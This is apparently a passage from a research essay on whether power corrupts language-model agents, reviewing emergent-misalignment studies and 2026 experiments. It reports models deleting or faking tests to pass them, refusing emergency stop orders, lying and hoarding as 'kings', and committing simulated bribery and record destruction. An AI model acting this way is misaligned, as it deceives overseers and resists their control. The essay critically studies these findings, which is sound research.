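If w, the probability of the tyrant persona, is 5%, the model acts selfishly 13.5% of the time. If signs of power raise w to 20%, the model acts selfishly 24% of the time. This raises the odds of the tyrant persona from 1:19 to 1:4, so the signs would have to be 4.75 times as common in text about tyrants as in text about the other personas.

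The model's own earlier actions are also part of the context. After one selfish act, the tyrant's weight would rise from 20% to 67%, and the chance of another selfish act would be 57%. After a fair act, the weight would drop to about 5% and the chance of a selfish act to 14%. Someone who saw only the runs that began with a selfish act would think power was gradually corrupting the agent, but the average chance of a selfish act across all runs would still be 24%.

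The average would rise over time only if the model had learned about characters who get worse. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that a model is continuing a whole story as well as playing a character, and that the story could resemble *Breaking Bad*, whose hero becomes corrupt. The assistant in such a story would not plan to go bad, so examining its character beforehand might not reveal the danger.

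### What human text says about power

Human text contains many true accounts of rulers who stole, took revenge or promoted their relatives, but it overrepresents such abuses. Newspapers report on corrupt officials more often than honest ones, and novelists prefer tyrants to competent administrators. Rulers have also written in their own defence. Julius Caesar's account of his conquest of Gaul presents one campaign after another as a reasonable response to a threat. A model could learn from such writing both how to abuse power and how to justify the abuse as a duty.

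Much of what people write about power condemns its abuse or praises restraint. Romans admired Cincinnatus, who was said to have given up a dictatorship and gone back to his farm. A book that denounces Nero still describes what he did, so the condemnation doesn't make a model less likely to predict such conduct. But it does teach the model to associate abuse of power with bad characters and restraint with good ones, and later training can use that association.

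Because of this mixture, a model may learn the stereotype of power rather than the true size of its effect. Something similar happens when models imitate participants in psychology experiments. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 15 social science studies. General-purpose models got the direction of an effect right about 80% of the time, but three frontier models misjudged its size by an average of 1.3 to 3.9 standard deviations, mostly by exaggerating it. They also tended to find effects where the human studies had found none.

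One reason is that the simulated people were too alike. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that power makes real people take $1 more on average and that their choices have a standard deviation of $4. The effect is 0.25 standard deviations, and about 60% of powerful people take more than the average powerless person. If simulated people also take $1 more but their choices have a standard deviation of only 50 cents, the effect is 2 standard deviations, and 98% of the powerful ones take more than the average powerless one, even though the average change is correct.

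Exceptions may also be harder for models to learn. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions. The general claim that power corrupts is a main effect, but a finding that it corrupts some people more than others would be an interaction.

Models also don't always respond to the same features of a situation as people do. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that models' answers diverged from people's when slight changes in wording greatly changed the meaning. An agent might therefore react more to words associated with tyrants, such as "throne", than to how much control it has.

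### Status in simulated conversations

There is direct evidence that models have learned how rank affects conversation. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models simulate dialogues between people of unequal rank, such as a principal and a teacher or a head chef and a sous chef. Earlier research had found that leaders say "we" more and "I" less than other people. Four of the six models reproduced this. In GPT-4.1's dialogues, words such as "I" and "me" made up 1.66% of the higher-ranking speaker's words and 2.32% of the lower-ranking speaker's.

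The researchers then tested whether rank affected persuasion and obedience. In some dialogues, one speaker tried to change the other's mind, and in others, one speaker made a request that a model should refuse. The table shows how often the speaker succeeded.

| Model | Persuasion, lower-ranking speaker | Persuasion, higher-ranking speaker | Harmful request, lower-ranking speaker | Harmful request, higher-ranking speaker |
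|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Higher rank raised persuasion by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points and compliance with harmful requests by 2.0 to 3.7 points. These differences are modest. GPT-5 judged the outcomes, and human annotators agreed with its judgements in only about 80% of cases. If the speakers' titles influenced GPT-5, this could have created part of the gap. The paper also gives two different figures for the larger Llama model's compliance gap, 2.1 points in one table and 1.1 in another.

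This is learned status behaviour, not corruption. The higher-ranking characters did not use their position for personal gain, and the compliance results describe how the character receiving the request behaved. Those results are still relevant to corruption because an agent that has learned to defer to rank may be less likely to refuse a corrupt order.

Vijjini and colleagues also compared versions of two other models, Mistral 7B and OLMo 32B, before and after preference tuning, which trains a model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Preference tuning hardly changed the effects of rank, and the researchers concluded that the persuasion and compliance effects come mainly from pre-training and the conversation itself. That is plausible, but the earlier versions had already learned from examples of good responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate pre-training. Post-training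 must also have some influence, since GPT-5 could suppress the effects when instructed to. When the researchers described the effect in the prompt and asked GPT-5 to avoid it, persuasion fell below 2% whoever was speaking. The smaller models changed much less.

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, suggests that models respond more to explicit instructions about rank than to subtle signs of it. Barkett had two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rate the sentiment of film reviews, see each other's ratings and decide whether to revise their own. When one copy was the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. When the copies had equal rank, they did so in 44% and 43% of trials. In a pilot study that mentioned only credentials and expertise,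 the gap was 6 percentage points and not statistically significant.

The prompts in the main experiment specified whose judgement should take precedence, so the senior copy may have been following instructions when it held firm. If so, the result provides little evidence about whether a model would infer a powerful role from its situation. But developers often tell agents what authority they have.

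Rank had no such effect when it contradicted ability. Barkett paired GPT-4.1-nano with an older, weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and made the weaker one senior. Both then gave way in about 75% of trials. Barkett suggests that the models implicitly represented which of them was more capable. But when neither had a rank, the stronger model gave way as often as the weaker one, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

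Barkett also points out that the models' training data almost certainly covered the psychology of status, including the 1972 experiment the study was based on. Any test of whether power corrupts a model has the same problem, because a model trained on accounts of the research could reproduce its published findings, including ones that later failed to replicate.

### How one cue can bring in a whole character

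The idea that a sign of power could lead a model to act like a tyrant assumes that one feature of a character brings the others with it. The best evidence for this comes from fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the model must have learned from the apparent intent as well as the code.

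Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that a malicious person is more likely than a helpful one to write such code for someone who hadn't asked for it. Training on the code therefore makes the model more likely to write as a malicious character in general, which corresponds to raising w in the toy example.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same spread after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers found that some internal features had become more active after the training. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original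 GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

A model can also learn a character who isn't a villain. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers, and its answers on unrelated political subjects moved in the same direction. Training on musical tastes, such as a preference for country music, had a similar effect.

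*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the character exists before the fine-tuning. Nadaf had a model process the same answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and recorded the pattern of differences in its internal activity. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning on harmful data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it is less surprising that nothing spread. Nadaf tested only one model, with 14 billion parameters.

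Other researchers doubt that fine-tuning simply swaps one character for another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that a fine-tuned model gave more evil answers when the question was closer to the training data in the original model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil answers was −0.73. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as code instead of advice, roughly halved the misconduct. Distance and format should matter less if the model had become evil in general.

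Li and colleagues' comparison with prompting is more relevant to power, since an agent usually learns of its authority from its context. When they told models to act evil, the misconduct had no consistent relationship with distance from the fine-tuning data. Their results are evidence against fine-tuning completely changing a model's persona, but they are compatible with a prompt making a model adopt a character that affects its answers on many subjects. However, an instruction to be evil is a much stronger cue than a sign of power, and none of these experiments used power as the cue.

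Harmful fine-tuning may also blur the differences between characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different people. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either extreme of the scale was 19% before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent after training on insecure code. A model damaged in this way might play both a just ruler and a tyrant more crudely, and slip from one to the other.

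### Training a better character

Post-training makes the tyrant persona less likely and other personas more likely. If it reduced the tyrant's starting weight in the toy example from 5% to 0.1%, the same signs of power would raise that weight to only about 0.5%, and the rate of selfish acts would rise from 10.1% to 10.3%. This assumes that post-training doesn't make the signs stronger evidence for the tyrant or change how selfish the other personas are.

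Safety training seems to make bad characters harder for a model to play. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that models portrayed characters less convincingly the less moral those characters were. Their performance fell most at the step to self-serving characters, and they did worst with traits such as deceitfulness and manipulativeness, which are also the traits of a corrupt official. But a model that plays an obvious villain badly might still behave selfishly in a task that nobody has described as villainous.

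Developers can also give models better examples to imitate. This may matter especially because the assistant persona is an AI, and powerful AIs in stories often behave worse than powerful people do. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a cliché of stories about AI takeover. They expect that adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data would help, and they cite Tice and colleagues, who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to pre-training data led to a better-behaved assistant, while adding descriptions of badly behaved AI led to a worse one. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants, partly serves the same purpose.

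A trained character can influence text outside the assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a harmless maths problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, including the result of the flip. It chose the side that led to the maths problem 88% of the time and the other side 1%. Across many versions of this test, the base model usually gave both sides about equal probability.

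Further training can undo this work, and can also repair the damage. Wang and colleagues found that a GPT-4o model without safety training was about as vulnerable to fine-tuning on bad advice as the ordinary version, so safety training had given little protection. But fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. In its summary of the persona selection model, Anthropic says it is less confident that the account will hold for future models with longer and more intensive post-training. Such models may depend less on characters from human text and more on whatever their training rewarded.

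A role that exists only in a model's context disappears when the context is gone, but training could make the role permanent, even if developers first removed the obviously bad material. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and deleted any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. So if a developer trained a new model on the output of an agent that had learned to abuse its power, the new model might pick up the same tendency, even if the output never mentioned power or abuse.

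## What language models do when experiments give them power

Even if a language model has learned from human text how powerful people behave, it may act differently when it has power itself. In several 2026 experiments, researchers put models in charge of shared money, a team, a government department or a computer. To show that power changes a model's behavior, an experiment should compare the same model with and without power while keeping the payoffs the same. It also matters whether the model treats the situation as a game, because taking all the money may then be an ordinary move and not a sign of corruption.

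### Bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, each copy takes $0 to $30, in multiples of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to $120, so the group can take $60 every round without shrinking the pool. If less than $12 remains, the pool is lost for good.

An agent that takes z dollars, when R dollars remain after everyone has taken, earns

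z/3 + R/4

Each extra dollar earns the agent 33 cents but reduces its share of the remainder by 25 cents, for a net gain of about 8 cents. The other three agents lose 25 cents each.

In one version, all four agents are equal and choose at the same time. The other three versions have a leader. In one, a boss moves last, after seeing what three workers took, but has the same $30 limit as they do. In another, a king also moves last and can take everything the three peasants leave in the pool. In the most extreme version, the king first tells the peasants how large the pool is, and may lie.

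The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds. The last column gives the share of the peasants' leftovers that an ordinary king took, averaged over rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie | King's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 26.4% |
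| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96.1% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |

Compared with the version with equals, survival fell by an average of 34.5% under a boss, 72.7% under a king and 87.3% under a king who could lie. Each percentage in the table comes from only five runs, so one run accounts for 20 points. But the overall pattern is too strong to be chance. In a regression on 120 runs of six of the models, the pool lasted 3.2 fewer rounds with a boss and 6.9 fewer with an ordinary king.

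The models differ so much that the average describes few of them well. For nine of the eleven, the pool under a king survived either in every run or in none. The split doesn't follow the models' age or general ability, since GPT-4o preserved the pool in every run and the newer GPT-5 in none. Developers have since released more capable models than any of these, and the table gives little basis for predicting how they would behave.

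### Greedy kings and patient kings

Selfishness alone doesn't explain a ruined pool, because a selfish king who planned ahead would protect it. Suppose the peasants take $12 each in every round and leave $84. A king who takes all of it in the first round earns 84/3 = $28 and then nothing. A king who takes $24 leaves $60, which doubles back to $120, and earns 24/3 + 60/4 = $23. After 11 rounds of this, the king can take all $84 in the 12th and last round, for a total of 11 × 23 + 28 = $281, ten times as much.

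The kings that emptied the pool at once were therefore bad at pursuing their own interests. In one run, GPT-4o-mini took $72 of the $78 left to it and described the remaining $6 as a reasonable amount for the pool to grow from. It had worked out its earnings for that round correctly but ignored the other 11. The same model could do the necessary sums when Borah tested it on them separately. (The prompts explained the doubling but not the $12 threshold for collapse, though a pool of $6 would have been nearly worthless anyway.)

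GPT-4o behaved much more like the patient king. It typically took about $15 a round, then about $75 in the last. In round 11 it wrote about keeping the pool sustainable, and in round 12, the last, it wrote that there was no longer any need to. Its authority and title were the same in both rounds, and only the future payoff from restraint had gone, so this is about as clear an incentive effect as these experiments provide. A patient king can therefore keep the pool alive as well as a fair one, so survival rates can't distinguish the two. GPT-4o was not purely calculating, since before the last round it usually took less than it could have without harming the pool.

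Part of the damage came from the peasants. In one run, the o3 peasants reasoned that the king would almost certainly take whatever they left, so each should take the full $30. Borah defines an agent's fair share as an eighth of the pool, or $15 when the pool is full. In o3, o4-mini, Grok and Gemini, peasants exceeded this share more often than kings did. Giving one agent the power to take everything can therefore ruin cooperation before that agent has taken anything. The leaders' behaviour also mattered, since pools collapsed sooner in models whose leaders took more (a correlation of −0.86 across the eleven models).

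Across six models, kings who could lie about the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, mostly understating it so that the peasants would take less. Lying increased the king's share but did not significantly shorten the life of the pool compared with having an ordinary king (p = 0.34). The prompts told kings that they could announce any amount and told peasants that the announcement might be false, so the lies were closer to bluffing in a game than to fraud.

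The prompt also gave the king a "sovereign right" to take any amount of what remained, and no agent had agreed to a limit, so a king who took everything broke no norm. Borah's experiment compares the same models with and without power under the same payoff formula, but the king gained new options along with the title. The experiment shows that some models use power destructively, but it doesn't establish that power corrupts them.

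### Taking away the crown

Models are trained on a lot of text about kings and peasants, so a model might take everything because kings in stories do. To test this, Borah repeated the king version with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, calling the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A".

Neither model changed much. GPT-4o-mini still destroyed the pool in all five runs, usually in the first round, and took 98.3% of what the others had left, compared with 96.1% as king. GPT-4o still preserved the pool in all five runs and took 30.0%, compared with 29.7% as king.

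Removing the word "king" did not make GPT-4o-mini visibly less greedy. This suggests that the greed came from what the agent could do and gain, rather than from the word prompting the model to write as a tyrant. The result is informative because titles do affect models in other settings, including simulated conversations between people of unequal rank.

But the test can't rule out imitation. A model could recognise a tyrant's position without the title, since an agent that moves last and can take everything is in much the same position whatever its name. The models may also have been imitating game theorists. The peasants played by o4-mini cited backward induction, the game-theory method of reasoning from the last round to the first. Such arguments are common in textbooks and papers about shared resources, and a model that had learned to write like a game theorist would take the same amount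 whether it was called king or Agent D. In that case, the incentives would matter only because the model was imitating people who respond to them.

The choice of models limits the test as well. The two models were at opposite extremes, since GPT-4o-mini took nearly everything and GPT-4o preserved the pool every time. A change of wording might more easily affect a model such as o3, whose pool survived in two runs out of five. Borah also ran the models at a setting that makes them choose the most likely next word each time, so the five runs were less independent than five separate groups of people would be. At settings that make the output more random, GPT-4o-mini's pool still always collapsed and GPT-4o's mostly survived, but those runs kept the royal titles.

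The models' explanations also changed with their power. Two people read about ten explanations from each model in each role and judged whether they showed concern for the group. They found such concern in 80% of GPT-5's explanations as boss, 25% as king and none as a king who could lie. Either a change of persona or a change in options would produce this drop. A boss can take at most $30, so sharing and self-interest seldom conflict sharply, while a king can gain much more in a single round.

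### What human kings did

Borah based the simulation on an experiment with people, which Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) describe in *Bosses and Kings*. They divided 280 students into groups of four, and each group played one round for real money. In the common-pool game, groups with a boss preserved about as much of the pool as groups of equals did (p = 0.71), while groups with a king preserved much less.

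Human kings withdrew an average of about $48 in the experiment by Cox and colleagues. Borah gives the average as $18.16 and reports that GPT-4o came closest to it, taking $17.40 in the first round. But Borah misread the original figures, which plot $30 minus the amount the king withdrew. The $18.16 is what kings took beyond the $30 that anyone else could take.

Borah's definition of the amount the peasants left also needs correcting. Borah gives $13.41 for people and defines it as everything in the pool when the king moves. But the GPT-4o-mini king could hardly have taken $72.60 from a pool of $15.20, the corresponding figure for that model. The numbers make sense only as the amount each peasant left out of a $30 allowance. The king would then have found $30 plus three times that amount in the pool, or about $70 for the human kings.

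With both corrections, the first-round comparison looks like this:

| King | Found in the pool | Took | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $84.00 | $17.40 | 21% |
| o3 | $60.60 | $12.60 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | $73.20 | $25.80 | 35% |
| People (19 kings) | $70.23 | $48.16 | 69% |
| o4-mini | $39.00 | $28.80 | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $75.00 | $60.00 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $75.60 | $72.60 | 96% |

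GPT-4o was therefore far more restrained than people. Even this comparison is unfair, because the human kings had no later rounds to protect. The last round of the simulation, which resembles a dictator game, matches their situation most closely. In that round, GPT-4o took about $75, more than the average human king.

Cox and colleagues also ran a version in which each player started with private money and could contribute some of it to a common fund. The king could then take the contributions. The possible payoffs were the same as in the common-pool version, and the peasants contributed about as much as peasants in that version had left in the pool. But the kings took only 63 cents more than the equivalent of the $30 limit, compared with $18.16 more in the common-pool version. People apparently felt freer to take from a pool that had belonged to everyone than to take what others had given.

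So payoffs alone can't explain how the human kings behaved. Borah left out the private-money version partly because standard theories predict the same behaviour in both versions, but that makes it a useful test for language models. A model that responded only to payoffs should act the same way in both, while one influenced by human ideas about property should take less from the contributors.

### Paying the manager

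The king is given power and can't lose it. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, studied agents that had to win a position of power and keep it. In the Hierarchical Game, five agents receive 20 tokens each round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60% and is split equally, so an agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributes. A manager sees who contributed what and can pay to fine or reward individual agents. In most versions, the group elects a manager every five rounds.

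The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, all since replaced by newer models. They compared an unpaid manager with one that received five extra tokens a round, and counted private messages that offered a deal. The figures are offers per 100 agent-rounds; an agent-round is one agent playing one round.

| Model | Unpaid manager | Paid manager |
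|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Paying the manager increased the number of models that made deals from two to five, and deals became less common when being manager cost tokens. Seyedin and colleagues describe this as corruption that appears when the job pays. But agents made most of these deals to win the position, before they had any power to abuse. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own earnings, and no rule forbade trading favours for votes, so an agent that campaigned for a better-paid job was following its instructions.

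Some of the deals were also innocent. In one of the researchers' examples of a deal offer, an agent proposes that both agents contribute 10 tokens, which would help the whole group. The researchers sorted the messages with pattern matching and another language model, and had not yet checked the categories against human judgement. They also report averages from five trials without a measure of variation, so Grok's increase from 0 to 1.4 may mean very little.

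This experiment varied the payoff and kept the manager's powers fixed, whereas a test of power would need to do the opposite. It is therefore better evidence about how models respond to incentives than about how they respond to power. The incentive affected some models but not GPT-4o, which made no offers with or without pay.

The manager also had little opportunity to steal, because fines destroyed the worker's tokens without enriching the manager, who had to pay to impose them. Authority mostly improved the group's results. Grok agents contributed something in only 16% of cases when they had no manager and couldn't communicate, but in every case when they could communicate and had a manager who could punish them. When a manager from one model family oversaw four workers from another, the managers recorded no fines or rewards.

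The elections were less reassuring, since groups made up of a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Managers could vote for themselves, and their opponents split the remaining votes, so a manager could stay in office without doing anything to entrench itself. Voters in a single-model group also had little reason to prefer a challenger that was another copy of the same model. The results don't establish that single-model groups were more loyal than mixed ones, because if both replaced managers 8.3% of the time, there would still be about a 10% chance of no replacements in 27 elections.

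Seyedin and colleagues also told some agents that the other players were real people. Five of the six models contributed about as often as when they believed they were playing with AI systems. These five were already contributing at least 96% of the time, so they had almost no room to contribute more. Perhaps they treated people and machines equally well, or regarded both situations as a game.

### Simulated governments

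Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave models roles such as the treasury, a parliament or a central bank, which are closer to public office than a token or a pool of imaginary dollars is. The agents wrote what their institutions did, and another model, acting as game master, decided the consequences. A third model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the transcripts in 28,112 segments and looked for abuses such as bribery, theft and the destruction of records.

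The researchers used three types of government, which they call communist, socialist and federal. The communist one concentrates power in a central executive, the socialist one has an elected parliament and a mixed economy, and the federal one divides power among the president, Congress and the courts. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the judge found at least one sufficiently serious abuse.

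| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except in models that reach the maximum rate almost everywhere. This is fair for GPT-5-mini and Claude, since Claude's rate varies by 70 percentage points between governments, while the two models differ by at most 47.5 points under the same government. But excluding the models that reach the maximum removes much of the evidence that the choice of model matters. Under the socialist government, the rate ranges from 10% for Claude to 100% for three of the Qwen models.

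The results also don't fit the researchers' explanation that distributed oversight prevents abuse. The federal government had an audit office, independent courts and a separate legislature, yet Claude did worse there than under the centralised communist government. Their suggestion that more capable models overwhelm the safeguards doesn't fit either, because the Qwen model with four billion parameters is much less capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chance may account for some of the pattern, since most cells contain only ten runs. A difference between 4 in 10 and 1 in 10 could easily be luck, though a difference between 8 in 10 and 1 in 10 is unlikely to be.

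The scoring makes high failure rates likely. A run failed if the judge flagged even one segment, and a typical run had roughly 150. If the judge flagged only 0.5% of innocent segments, about half of honest runs would fail. On a sample of 200 segments, 82% of the judge's flags agreed with the majority view of human readers. The judge also missed about a quarter of the cases that people considered corrupt, so the researchers call their rates conservative. That is reasonable for single segments but not for whole runs, where false alarms add up. The federal government may also have produced longer transcripts because it had 28 agents, compared with 21 and 23 in the others.

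Every agent in this simulation held office, so there is no comparison with the same model out of power. The rules and institutions changed between governments, but the agents had no fixed payoffs, which makes an incentive effect hard to identify. Imitation is a more serious possibility here than in the king game. An agent that has to write what the Politburo does next is close to writing fiction, and it may include corruption because that makes a good story. When the researchers removed the labels "communist", "socialist" and "us_federal" from GPT-5-mini's prompts, they saw the same broad pattern. The labels therefore weren't essential, but the model could still recognise a communist government from the mention of a Politburo.

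### An administrator with the keys

Models behaved much better in *SysAdmin* (2026), by Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, which put seven models in charge of a Linux computer inside a sealed test environment. Each run consisted of ten tasks, such as configuring a server or creating a user account, and the models could see the results of automatic tests of their work. The researchers looked for power-seeking that the tasks didn't require, such as models giving themselves extra access, hoarding resources or hiding their actions.

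A judge model flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, or 1.82%. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these, which leaves 1.43%. They checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed and found no missed cases, so they assumed that there were none among the rest. After correction, the rates by model were:

| Model | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
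| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

Even Gemini's rate may reflect confusion more than ambition. The model often started the next task on the list without instructions, guessing what to do from the task's name. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged all seven models, including itself. To check the judge, the researchers explicitly told a model to acquire extra privileges, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that it could catch blatant cases, but not necessarily subtle ones.

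The low rate doesn't contradict the results of the king game, because Azarm and colleagues tested whether models would seek more power than they needed, not whether they would abuse power they already had. The test machine had no other users for a model with administrator access to exploit. The experiment also didn't include a version in which the same model did the same tasks with less access, so it can't show whether access made any model behave worse.

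Some of the behaviour that the researchers counted separately is closer to corruption. GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to set up a server and then deleted the script that tested it. GPT-5-mini couldn't build a database program, so it read the tests and wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers. Both models used their control of the machine to get a better result than they had earned, as an official might falsify an inspection report. They scored over 0.08 for this kind of cheating, while every other model scored less than 0.03.

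In some runs, the prompt included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed less than 70% of the tests, and in some it included a warning that reviewers would look for cheating. GPT-5.2 cheated most when it received both warnings, so the threat of termination may have outweighed the warning about reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 often responded to the threat by going back to repair tasks it had failed, and openly said so. Yet power-seeking in general was less common with the threat alone (1%) than with neither warning (2%). With ten runs per model in each condition, such differences could easily be due to chance.

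The researchers also sent an emergency order to stop, which included a code from the model's original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused it in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70%. The researchers left these refusals out of the 1.82%, although their own definition of power-seeking covers resisting termination. Claude's stated reason was that the order had arrived as an ordinary user's message and could have come from an impostor. A careful human administrator might have given the same reason, so not every refusal should count as a grab for power. But because the 1.82% excludes all the refusals, it doesn't show that the models were almost perfectly obedient.

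### Separating incentives from imitation

A better experiment would make the two explanations predict different behaviour. In the king game, a selfish agent and an imitation tyrant both have reason to take money in a single round. Suppose instead that an agent earned a fraction a of each dollar it took:

a·z + R/4

Each dollar taken would then change the king's earnings by a − 1/4. In Borah's version, a is 1/3, so the king profits from taking. If a were 1/5, every dollar taken would cost the king 5 cents. A king maximizing its payoff would then leave everything in the pool, but one acting out a stereotype might still take money.

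Researchers could vary the wording of the prompt as well as *a*. Half the runs would describe a king with a sovereign right, and the other half a clerk who closes the accounts. If changing *a* altered the model's conduct and changing the description didn't, that would be good evidence for an incentive effect. If the description mattered when *a* stayed the same, the model would have to be responding to something in the text. Each game should last one round, so that restraint aimed at later gains isn't mistaken for fairness. It should also be unfamiliar enough that the model can't recall a textbook answer.

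Researchers would also need about 23 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a model that empties the pool in 40% of runs and one that does so in 80%. Runs are easy to repeat with language models, so there is little reason to stop at five.

To test for corruption, the researchers would also have to ask each agent beforehand how much a responsible leader should take, then see whether those who became leaders took more. Bendahan and colleagues did this with human leaders. A model might name a modest amount only because it had learned that this is the proper answer, so the researchers should ask agents without power to make the same choice on someone else's behalf. If only the leaders exceeded the amount they had named, and did so even when taking earned them nothing, neither the payoffs nor a general habit of saying the right thing could explain it.
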